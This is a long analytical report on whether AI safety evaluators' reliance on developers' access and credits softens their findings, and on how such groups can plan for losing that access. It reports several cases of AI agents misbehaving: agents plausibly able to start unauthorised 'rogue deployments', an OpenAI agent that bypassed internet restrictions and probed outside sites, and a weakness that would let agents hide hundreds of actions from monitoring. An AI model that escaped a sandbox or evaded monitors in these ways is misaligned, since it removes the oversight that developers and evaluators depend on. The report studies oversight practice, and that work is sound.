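In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Transluce says its access is not comparable. Transluce negotiated the terms and has an interest in good relations with OpenAI, so its statement is strong evidence that the pilots fall short of the promise.

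Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the US broadcaster NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages could show whether staff had worried about a model before its release or had explained away a bad test result, details that formal documents may leave out.

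Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack, so he knew how outside access worked in practice. But OpenAI had fired him and two other safety employees, which gave him a reason to resent the company.

The planned work with METR is also less extensive than METR proposed in October, when it said that outside researchers should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, points out that OpenAI acknowledged this difference in a footnote to its announcement.

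OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can obtain official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance for frontier models, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

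The reply answers some of the criticism about what the assessors can do, but it does not show that OpenAI kept its promise. Transluce's access may be adequate for reviewing a set of alignment tests, which does not require reading Slack. It would be much less adequate for finding out whether OpenAI had ignored warnings or was keeping its safety commitments, because the evidence might be in conversations that no assessor thought to ask for. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, which he says nobody forced OpenAI to set up, but maintains that they do not meet Altman's commitment.

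Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 that involves broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details. Transluce would be wise to settle them before it delivers its first report, so that OpenAI cannot make the next round depend on what the report contains.

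## Judging whether reliance changes what a group says

An evaluator may soften its work to keep a developer's goodwill, even if the developer never asks it to and the contract gives the evaluator full control of the text. Readers can seldom see this happen, so they have to judge from what evaluators admit, the criticism they publish anyway, and studies of similar relationships in medicine and social media.

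### Influence without a threat

Suppose an evaluator is deciding whether to publish a criticism of a developer. The criticism is worth *v* to the public. There is a chance *p* that the developer will respond by ending access, which would cost the evaluator future work worth *L*. An evaluator that cares only about the good its work does should publish if

*v* > *pL*

If losing access would prevent 20 future assessments, a 1% chance of losing it is an expected loss of a fifth of an assessment. Publishing a serious finding is easily worth that risk, but publishing a passing criticism may not be. Dependence should therefore suppress minor criticisms before major ones, and it can do so even when everyone acts in good faith.

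The same calculation can affect an evaluator's choice of topic. A group that needs a developer's consent has a reason to propose studies the developer will probably accept. Mother Jones notes that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, and a researcher who has learned to expect a refusal might not ask.

Once the work is under way, the evaluator can describe a flaw in milder words. It can describe each developer separately without saying which did worst. It can also accept a redaction it thinks unjustified to save its influence for a more important dispute.

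Developers can also get milder reports by choosing milder evaluators. Suppose five groups criticise a developer in 60% of their reports and five others do so in 20%. If the developer worked with all ten, 40% of the reports would be critical. If it worked with only one of the stricter groups and four of the milder ones, the figure would fall to 28%, even though no group had changed how it works.

OpenAI's choice of assessors in November 2026 doesn't clearly fit this pattern. Mowshowitz considers all four good choices, and OpenAI picked METR after METR had helped write an embarrassing report on the Hugging Face attack. But he also mentions a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, another of the four, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Owners who might sell their evaluator have a reason to please the likely buyer, and a disclosure of free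 tokens would not reveal that incentive.

### METR's account of its restraint

The most direct evidence is an evaluator's account of its own behaviour. In its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, METR wrote that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies and that this had affected some of its judgements. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies' capabilities or safety. METR said it still stood by its claims and conclusions.

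METR listed these omissions among the effects of its relationships with the companies, which suggests that it would otherwise have included some of the claims. Their loss may not matter much, since a careful author would cut a weak and marginal claim about anyone. But METR did not say whether it was equally strict with weak claims that made the companies look good. If it was not, the report could favour the companies overall even if every sentence in it was true.

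Readers probably lost more because METR avoided comparing the companies. All four companies in the pilot gave METR access for the same period, from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Few outsiders have been better placed to compare them, and a government deciding which company to inspect first would want METR's view. METR may have had good reasons not to compare them. The companies' information may not have been comparable, and a company that expected to come last might have refused to take part.

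METR still reached the unwelcome conclusion that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It thought the agents could not yet make these deployments highly robust, but expected that to change substantially within months. METR published this main finding and dropped some of the asides, which is consistent with the calculation above. However, it stated the finding about the companies' agents in general, so no single company had to answer for it.

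METR's admission covers only the restraint its staff noticed. If they had come to see things as the companies do, some criticisms may never have occurred to them, and they could not have listed those. The admission also does not show that METR is more restrained than other evaluators, most of which have published nothing comparable about themselves.

In an earlier case, METR agreed to remove details of how OpenAI had responded to one of its recommendations. In October 2025, METR (2025) published a review of the methods OpenAI had used to assess the dangers of gpt-oss, its open-weight models. METR had recommended that OpenAI give clear criteria for its Preparedness thresholds, the levels of danger at which OpenAI's policy calls for stronger safeguards. To show how OpenAI had responded, METR's draft review cited differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier version. OpenAI asked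 METR to remove these details because it considers the contents of drafts confidential.

METR says the edit did not change its conclusions, and it told readers what kind of material it had removed. But the removed passage was evidence of how OpenAI had responded to outside advice. OpenAI's own account of which recommendations it followed, and why, stayed in the document it published with the models, so readers had that account without some of METR's evidence for checking it.

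METR had more editorial freedom in the *Frontier Risk Report* than in some of its later work. In June 2026, a month after that report, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. METR received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and raw chains of thought, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post, as METR disclosed at the top. A communications team's job includes protecting the company's reputation, so a reader has reason to wonder whether METR wrote the post with that team in mind, even if the team asked for no changes.

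### Criticism from groups that depend on access

The review of Anthropic that METR published in May 2026 is evidence that dependence does not regularly silence evaluators. Anthropic had argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR concluded that the relevant section of the report did not adequately support this claim.

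Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the results were weak evidence about the overall level of risk because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In its summary of the results, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

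METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence. Its other evidence included its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.

The way METR published the review is also evidence of independence. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version of its report, so it wrote an updated, milder review to match. It could have released only the update, but it published both and recommended that readers use the original, which assessed the report as Anthropic first submitted it. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR its deepest access yet, so the criticism did not end the relationship.

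But this criticism was fairly easy for Anthropic to tolerate. METR agreed with the overall conclusion, and Anthropic could fix most of the problems by rewriting a section and running a better survey. The review shows that METR will say a developer's argument is bad. It is weaker evidence of what METR would do if publishing could cost the developer a lot of revenue, as it could if METR found a model too dangerous to release shortly before the developer planned to start selling it.

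According to the newsletter analysis *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores companies' safety practices, has downgraded Anthropic three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, although Anthropic still consistently ranks first. SaferAI's main funder, Jaan Tallinn, led a $124 million investment round in Anthropic in 2021, and an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its methods. These ties did not prevent the downgrades. Still, readers should be careful about attributing a favourable finding to free access, because it might equally reflect the interests of a donor or an adviser.

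A list of the criticism a group has published can't show whether the group withheld any. A group that published three critical findings and withheld a fourth would look just like a group that had only three.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that the alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The three researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak, had all posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks.

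According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak was OpenAI's contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it had fired him because of the way he communicated with METR, but did not tell him what he had said or when. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

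OpenAI gave Wang a different reason: she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and that its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. She said she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately.

The three sent an open letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees denying that they had mishandled information outside established procedures, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They argued that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the investigation, that Korbak believed he was following the norms of the time, and that Balesni had consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. They also said they had talked to board members and senior executives about their outside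 contacts, as Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports.

OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. On 9 October it said its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three described in their letter. It told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It has not publicly described the breach.

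OpenAI's first statement and the accounts of Korbak and Balesni both link the dismissals to contact with an outside evaluator. They differ on whether the researchers broke reasonable rules on confidential information or OpenAI used the rules as a pretext. Outsiders cannot settle this without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, observes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's track record. That record explains their suspicion but does not establish what happened. Mowshowitz also accepts that OpenAI may have legal or ethical reasons for withholding details.

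The dismissals could weaken evaluations even if OpenAI was right to fire all three. An employee who is unsure which conversations with an evaluator are allowed may avoid them all. The evaluator would miss problems that only insiders know about, and its report would be milder even though its standards had not changed. The three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

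METR declined to comment on the dismissals. It may have wanted to stay out of an employment dispute whose facts it could not fully know, or to protect its relationship with OpenAI. OpenAI did not cut METR off, and named it as an assessor about six weeks later.

### Nonprofit leaders who asked for anonymity

In October 2025, many nonprofit leaders asked to speak anonymously to protect their groups from retaliation, according to TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley scares AI security advocates*. This suggests that fear affected what they would say under their own names. It does not show that they feared losing tokens or model access, or that retaliation was likely.

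They had another reason to be afraid at the time. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, as part of its legal battle with Elon Musk. The groups considered the subpoenas overly broad and a form of intimidation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the advocacy group The Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted to know about every former employee and congressional office his group had spoken to, according to Futurism.

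An advocacy group can work without a developer's credits, but it still has to pay lawyers. The anonymity requests are therefore stronger evidence that nonprofits worried about developers' general power than that free access made them quiet. An evaluator with no in-kind support could have the same worry.

### What drug trials and Meta's election research add

Too few AI evaluations have been published to measure how developers' support affects them, but researchers have studied companies' influence on medical research for decades. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence network Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by source of funding. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer had favourable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable overall conclusions 1.34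 times as often. If 50 of every 100 other studies had favourable effectiveness results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

The review also found that conclusions matched the study's own results less often in sponsored studies, at 0.83 times the rate in other studies. That would be consistent with authors reporting their data accurately but describing it too favorably.

Differences in study quality did not appear to explain the gap, since sponsored studies did about as well as others on most standard measures of bias and more often kept participants or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. Companies may have influenced results in other ways, for example by choosing a weak comparison treatment or by not publishing disappointing trials. Some may have sponsored the trials they most expected to succeed. The review compares existing studies, so it cannot separate these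 explanations or prove that sponsorship caused the whole difference.

Drug trials are an imperfect comparison for AI evaluations. A drug company often pays for a trial, designs it and holds the data, whereas METR takes no payment and designs its own tests. That should make METR's findings less susceptible to company influence than those of a sponsored trial. But an evaluator cannot buy an unreleased model the way a medical researcher can often buy a drug.

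A similar study of AI evaluators would need many more reports than exist. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 64%, at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need roughly 200 reports written with developers' support and 200 written without it. METR's list includes only three without company involvement, all of Chinese models, so any difference in tone might be due to the models rather than to company involvement.

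Meta's research on the 2020 US election resembles embedded evaluation more closely. Outside academics worked with Meta employees on experiments that changed what people saw on Facebook and Instagram. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that reduced the posts 23,377 users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. The researchers found no detectable effect on eight measures of political attitudes that they had specified in advance.

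Meta did not pay the academics, and they controlled the final text of their papers. But Meta funded the research, and its employees handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, a communication researcher who observed the project as its independent rapporteur, judged the research rigorous and trustworthy in *Independence by permission* (*Science*, 2023). He did not recommend the project as a model, however, because the academics had been independent only as far as Meta allowed.

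Wagner's main concern was Meta's influence over the research agenda. Meta's staff knew far more than the academics about the company's data and systems, and they framed workflow choices in ways that affected which studies came first. The academics could write whatever they liked, but they had less control over which questions they studied. Wagner recommended that outsiders in future projects have access to the raw data, learn how the platform works internally, help set priorities and not rely wholly on the company for funding.

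His article is one observer's account of one project, so it contains no estimate of how much Meta's influence changed the findings. A later dispute shows how a company's decisions can affect a study even when its authors write freely. Another of the experiments compared the usual feed with a chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Science* that Meta had temporarily changed its usual algorithm during the experiment in ways that reduced misinformation. If so, the experiment compared the chronological feed with a version of the normal feed that had less misinformation than usual. An AI evaluator could face the same problem if a developer temporarily strengthened its monitoring during an assessment.

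### Whether access makes criticism better

Evaluators defend their reliance on developers by arguing that they could not find the most important problems from outside. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this argument in detail. Some of the worst dangers may arise when a developer uses a model internally, long before release, and many depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether the developer's monitors cover every use of it. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo points out that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development.

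Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. METR's review of Anthropic used non-public material, and METR could describe how the four companies monitored their agents only because the companies told it. METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face attack used internal records to reveal the attack's scale. Outsiders would have struggled to support criticism like this.

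In September, Apollo wrote that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, but in November it accepted a pilot with much narrower access. Apollo may have thought that a limited pilot was the best way to get more access, or it may have lowered its standard to secure the work. Its reports on the pilot can help readers judge which explanation is right, because Apollo has promised to list the questions it could not assess.

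The effect of access on what the public learns depends on how much more the evaluator finds and how much of it the evaluator publishes. Suppose an outsider has a 20% chance of finding a serious problem, if there is one, and always reports it, while an embedded evaluator has a 60% chance of finding it. The public is more likely to hear about the problem from the embedded evaluator as long as that evaluator publishes more than a third of what it finds. With these numbers, access is worth having even if it leads the evaluator to withhold half of its findings.

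Readers may put too much trust in a favourable report. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has the problem, neither evaluator raises false alarms, and the embedded evaluator publishes only half the problems it finds. The table shows how likely the problem still is after each evaluator reports nothing wrong.

| Evaluator | Chance of finding the problem | Share of findings published | Chance that the problem exists after a favourable report |
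|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 20% | 100% | 8.2% |
| Embedded, publishes everything | 60% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Embedded, publishes half | 60% | 50% | 7.2% |

The restrained evaluator's favourable report is still slightly more informative than the outsider's. But a reader who assumes the evaluator publishes everything will estimate the remaining risk at 4.3% when it is 7.2%. The evaluator's reputation for deep access makes that mistake more likely.

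Access therefore probably makes criticism better founded, and the examples from METR support this. There is much less evidence that it makes the public record more critical overall, because nobody can count the criticisms that evaluators withheld. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* argues that financial dependence limits what a group will criticise and dependence on access limits what it can test, though METR's account suggests that access can limit both.

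One partial solution is to use several evaluators with different ties to a developer. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, asks companies to embed multiple organisations and encourage them to share where their conclusions differ. If a group that relies on a developer and a group that doesn't reach the same conclusion, dependence is less likely to explain it. But both groups would need to examine the same question, and the developer may have given the evidence to only one of them.

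### Signs a reader can check

A reader can look for the following signs in an evaluator's reports and on its website. Each is stronger evidence when it recurs across several reports, because an unusual project can explain a single omission.

| Sign | Why it helps | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| A note on who reviewed or approved the text, as in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | It tells the reader whether the developer could have blocked the report | Whether the evaluator softened its draft before the review |
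| A description of edits and redactions, as in METR's review of gpt-oss | The reader can judge how much evidence is missing | Whether the missing evidence would have changed the reader's mind |
| A list of requests that the developer refused | It shows where the developer limited the work | Which requests the evaluator never made because it expected a refusal |
| A test plan published before the results | The reader can see whether the evaluator dropped a test or changed its standard for a bad result | Why the evaluator chose that topic |
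| Direct comparisons between developers | An evaluator that makes them risks offending the one that did worst | Whether an evaluator that avoids them is timid or lacks comparable data |
| Findings that are costly to the developer | They show that the evaluator will publish some bad news | What else it found and left out |
| Continued access after a critical report | It suggests that the developer tolerates that degree of criticism | Whether harsher criticism would have ended the relationship |
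| Similar standards for developers that gave no support | A double standard would be a warning | Whether a difference in tone reflects favouritism or a real difference between models |
| The evaluator's other ties, such as donors, advisers and possible buyers | They may explain a favourable finding better than free tokens do | Whether any of those people influenced the work |

METR labels its past assessments, for example in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which makes its standards easier to compare than those of most groups. A reader could compare how METR describes failures of about the same size in two reports on similar tests, one from a partnership and one without company involvement. If METR called a failure by DeepSeek's model a serious concern and a similar failure by OpenAI's model a limitation, the difference would need explaining. There may be a good explanation,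 because METR often knows more about a partner's safeguards than about those of a company that gave it nothing.

Readers should also compare a report's summary with its detailed results. In the drug studies, conclusions matched results less well when the research was sponsored. An evaluator that wants to avoid giving offence can do so most easily in the summary, because that is the part journalists and officials read. If the summary is noticeably more favourable than the results, readers should rely on the results. Even if the two agree, the evaluator may have chosen tests that the developer was likely to pass.

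## Preparing for the loss of credits or access

Free support can end because credits run out or expire, or because the developer retires a model, closes a programme, blocks an account or pauses its own work for security reasons. It can also end because a government intervenes or the developer objects to something the recipient has published. Most of the documented interruptions to AI model access had causes other than retaliation for criticism, which is what many nonprofits worry about most.

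### Expired credits and retired models

Expiry is the easiest loss to plan for because a group knows the date from the start. For example, a group whose OpenAI research credits expire at the end of August should apply in time for the company's June review, because waiting for the September review would leave it without credits until October or November.

A developer can retire a model with much less warning. In 2021 OpenAI released Codex, a version of GPT-3 adapted for writing code, as a free limited beta. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* reports that OpenAI closed access on 23 March 2023, before the beta had ended. Users had three days' notice. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, called the shutdown a major strategic mistake because it shook people's confidence in OpenAI as a platform to build on. He noted that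 people used Codex for many things besides code, partly because it had been free for over a year.

GPT-3.5 could replace Codex for help with programming, but not for repeating an experiment on Codex. A Twitter user, jkronand (2023), warned that research outside the major companies would become extremely difficult if those companies stopped supporting models after a year. Someone replied that academics should have been using open-source software.

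OpenAI then said it would keep Codex available to researchers through its Researcher Access Program. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* objected that the application process was opaque and that access would last only for an unspecified "limited period of time". It added that OpenAI regularly updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and kept fixed versions of them for only three months. Peer review often takes longer than that, so a referee might have been unable to repeat an experiment before the paper appeared.

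The Codex beta is also the closest documented case of a developer ending a free programme. OpenAI's partial reversal suggests that complaining quickly can work, at least when many users do it.

### Security pauses

On 23 July 2026, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations, found some in which Claude might have accessed the internet, and stopped all such evaluations the same day. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its own evaluations paused only briefly, but outside evaluations of unreleased models were paused for longer. Reuters reported on 31 August that the outside evaluations had resumed after "several weeks", so the pause lasted at most 39 days. An evaluator with only a month of access, as METR had for its *Frontier Risk Report*, could have lost the whole month.

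The pause also affected evaluators that had done nothing wrong. The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July resulted from a setup mistake in one outside test environment, but Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models in general.

When testing resumed, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices:

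- Run tests in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that by default has no internet access and connects only to the model's API.
- Check the sandbox before every evaluation, and have the model try to escape from it under close human supervision.
- Confirm that each challenge is solvable, because agents that cannot complete a task often look for other ways to do it.
- State in every prompt what the model may and may not do.
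- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and stop any run that goes out of bounds.

These precautions are sensible, but a small evaluator might need weeks of engineering to adopt them and would remain without access until then. Anthropic does not require them of customers who use models with the normal safeguards, so a group studying public versions of Claude would have been disrupted much less.

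OpenAI's pause in September was shorter. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to a statement quoted in Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference means running a trained model, and tool use includes letting it run programs or search for information. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September but did not say how long it would last or which other models it covered, according to Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026).

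OpenAI resumed training and internal inference on 1 October. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) puts the pause at 11 days, counting from the incident rather than the announcement. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October. OpenAI may have told its partners sooner.

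It is unclear whether the pause stopped any outside evaluators. Read literally, OpenAI's statement would cover an evaluator's tests of its most capable models if the models could use tools. But OpenAI did not mention outside evaluators in it, and press reports do not name any that had to stop. OpenAI's later changes concerned its research environments, which are separate from the ones customers use. Groups using free tokens on released models were therefore probably unaffected, while those testing unreleased models may have had to wait.

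More pauses are likely. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that this was OpenAI's second halt in three months and that the company expects to have to "hit pause" again. A pause can also occur without an accident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, cited both the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might have reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity.

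Pauses at different developers can also coincide. Anthropic reviewed its transcripts in July because OpenAI had disclosed that attack, and both companies halted some of their work that summer. A group that relied on one as a backup for the other could have lost access to unreleased models at both.

Governments can interrupt access too. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all use of its most advanced models by foreign nationals, according to The Independent's *Cyber security experts warn White House of ‘dangerous’ Anthropic ban* (2026). Security researchers and leaders from Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom signed an open letter asking officials to reverse the restrictions. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Facebook's former security chief, Alex Stamos, says the government had set a precedent against using American models for defensive security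 research. It is unclear whether any safety nonprofit lost access, but one with foreign staff could have, even if it had good relations with Anthropic.

### Blocked accounts and unwelcome research

Automated evaluations can look like abuse even when the requests are harmless. In March 2024 Midjourney, which makes an image generator, indefinitely banned every employee of its rival Stability AI. According to a report quoted by Holwerda on the technology site OSNews, Midjourney had detected "botnet-like" activity and suspected one Stability employee of trying to copy prompts and images in bulk. An evaluator that plans to send thousands of automated requests should tell the developer beforehand, so the developer's staff can recognise the traffic.

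The best-documented case of a company cutting off critical researchers comes from social media. The Ad Observatory at New York University (NYU) asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political ads they saw on Facebook. On 3 August 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' personal accounts and API access, along with the project's apps and pages. Bloomberg's *Facebook Disables Accounts Tied to NYU Research Project* (2021) reports that Facebook said the researchers were scraping data (collecting it automatically) in violation of its terms.

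The NYU researchers said Facebook was trying to control research that made it look bad (Los Angeles Times, *Facebook shuts down NYU academics’ research on ads, citing ‘data scraping’*, 2021). They had used their access to find misinformation in political ads and flaws in Facebook's public ad library. Laura Edelson, who led the project, said Facebook shut it down hours after the team told the company they were studying disinformation about the January 6 attack on the US Capitol (Flux, 2021). She told The Next Web (2021) that Facebook was using privacy as a pretext and should not have a veto over who studies it.

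Facebook said it cut off the researchers to comply with a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but a senior FTC official, Samuel Levine, called this inaccurate, according to NYU Tandon's *FTC rejects Facebook’s justification for cutting off researchers as ‘inaccurate’*. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which represented Edelson and a colleague, said Levine's letter also criticised Facebook for not telling the FTC in advance. The Markup pointed out that Facebook left the browser extension alone and blocked the accounts the researchers needed to use its public research tools. That is odd if Facebook's main concern was the data the extension collected.

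But Facebook had sent the researchers a cease-and-desist letter before the November 2020 election, so the January 6 study cannot be the whole explanation. Levine's letter also did not settle whether the researchers had broken Facebook's terms. They at least had months of warning that they might lose access. More than two dozen other researchers and journalists, including a group studying vaccine misinformation, also lost access to the Facebook data they got through the project. A group that shares its access should warn its partners of this risk and give them copies of the data they need.

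Midjourney also banned two users who had publicised problems with its image generator. In December 2023, the artist Reid Southen posted images suggesting that the generator could infringe copyright. Midjourney revoked his access and erased his history the same day, according to Marcus. Southen told Xfire (*Midjourney criticized on social media after concerns were raised about potential infringement*) that others had posted similar images but Midjourney banned him because he was critical. Midjourney did not say which rule he had broken, and he said it changed its terms within 48 hours. Open Terms Archive, which tracks such changes, recorded a new explicit prohibition on infringing intellectual property, with a permanent ban as a possible penalty.

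The second user, Tim Boucher, had found a way to generate nude images with Midjourney. He told The Daily Dot that the company permanently deleted his account less than 24 hours after an article about the method appeared on 1 February 2024. According to The Debrief, he asked for a refund, the reason for the ban and the images he had made for his books and art, and had received no reply by the time the site published its report. Both men inferred Midjourney's motive from the timing, and the company may have had reasons it didn't give. Boucher's case also shows that paying for access doesn't guarantee keeping it, since he had a subscription.

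### Whether safety nonprofits have lost access for criticism

There seems to be no publicly documented case of an AI safety nonprofit losing credits or model access because it criticised a developer. The closest example followed OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in October 2026. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that one of them, Tomek Korbak, worried that the company would use the firings "as a pretext to pull back from METR". KJZZ reports that Mikita Balesni had the same worry, but OpenAI did not pull back.

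METR continued to publish unwelcome findings about OpenAI. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported new weaknesses they had found during an earlier pilot review of OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. In November OpenAI named METR as one of its four assessors.

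The absence of known cases may mean developers rarely retaliate. They have reason not to, since cutting off a well-known evaluator after a critical report would draw attention to the report. A small group with few allies in the press is less protected.

Retaliation may also be hard to see. A developer can let credits lapse, offer fewer tokens or stop answering emails. Anthropic does not explain rejections from its research credit programme, so an applicant that had criticised the company could not tell whether the criticism had counted against it. A confidentiality agreement may forbid a group to say that it lost access, and a group that is free to speak may stay quiet in the hope of getting access back.

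There is also too little evidence to rule out a substantial risk. Even if nonprofits had published ten harsh reports without losing access, that would not rule out a 26% chance of a cut-off per report. At that rate, they would still keep their access through all ten about one time in 20 (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). A group should therefore prepare for this kind of loss even though it can't point to a precedent.

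### Protecting the research

The best preparation depends on how much warning the group is likely to get and whether it can buy a replacement.

| How support ends | Likely warning | Can cash replace it? | Most useful preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits expire | Months | Yes | An early application for more |
| Developer retires a model | Three days for Codex; often longer | No, if the study concerns that model | Finished test runs and saved transcripts |
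| Security pause | None | No, for unreleased models | Other work for the staff |
| Government order | Possibly none | Not while the order applies | Tests that run on other models |
| Developer blocks an account | Possibly none | Not from that developer | Records outside the developer's systems |
| Developer ends a free allowance | Whatever the agreement requires | Yes, for released models | A cash reserve |

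Saved transcripts let a group keep analysing a model it can no longer use. For every attempt, the group should save the prompts, replies, any visible reasoning, commands the model ran, settings, date and number of tokens. After losing access, it can't try new prompts, but it can still regrade the answers by a different standard, look for behaviour it had not thought of at the time, or let another researcher check its conclusions.

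The group should keep these records on storage that the developer does not control, because they can disappear with an account, as Southen's history did. Storage costs very little. At about four characters a token, the 1,368 attempts in the earlier worked example would fill about a gigabyte if the program saved only the new text at each step. Records from unreleased models need tighter security, and before testing begins the group should negotiate the right to keep them.

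A group should record the exact model version that produced each result. Developers often offer both a general name that always points to the latest version and dated names for fixed versions. If a group uses the general name and the developer updates the model halfway through a study, the results will come from two different models. Using a fixed version avoids this, but the developer will eventually retire it, so the group should look up the retirement date before starting. It should also begin with the tests that need that version and leave work that could be done with any model until later.

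When a developer announces that it will retire a model, the group should run a sample of its tests on both the old model and the replacement while both are available. Suppose the old model solves 40% of the sample and the new one solves 55%. If the new model later solves 56% of the full set, most of the improvement over the group's old results probably came with the change of model. Without results from both models on the same tests, the group might mistake a change in its testing program for a change in the models.

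Tests should also run on models from at least two developers. This is easier if the code that calls each developer's API is separate from the tasks and the grading. The group should run a few tasks on its backup model every month, because an untested backup may fail when it is needed. It should already have an account with the second developer and any exemption it needs from that developer's usage policy.

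Many groups also use a model to grade answers, and replacing that grader can change the scores even if the model being tested stays the same. A group can check a new grader against a few hundred answers that people have already graded. If the old grader agreed with people on 95% of the answers and the new one agrees on 85%, the group should not directly compare scores from the two graders.

Open-weight models are the most durable backup because a developer cannot withdraw a copy that the group has already downloaded. A study of one particular model cannot continue on a backup, but the group could put the same questions to another model and write a different paper. The group should decide in advance which projects it would continue, change or drop, and tell their funders.

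### How much cash to hold

A reserve pays for essential tokens while the group looks for new support. If the free tokens keep coming during the notice period, the amount needed is

reserve = essential monthly use × (months needed to find new support − months of notice)

Suppose a group uses $60,000 worth of tokens a month at list price, of which only $20,000 is essential. If it gets no notice and takes five months to find new support, it needs 5 × $20,000 = $100,000 in reserve to keep the essential work going. To continue all its work, it would need $300,000.

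| Notice | Months to cover | Reserve for essential use | Reserve for all use |
|---|---|---|---|
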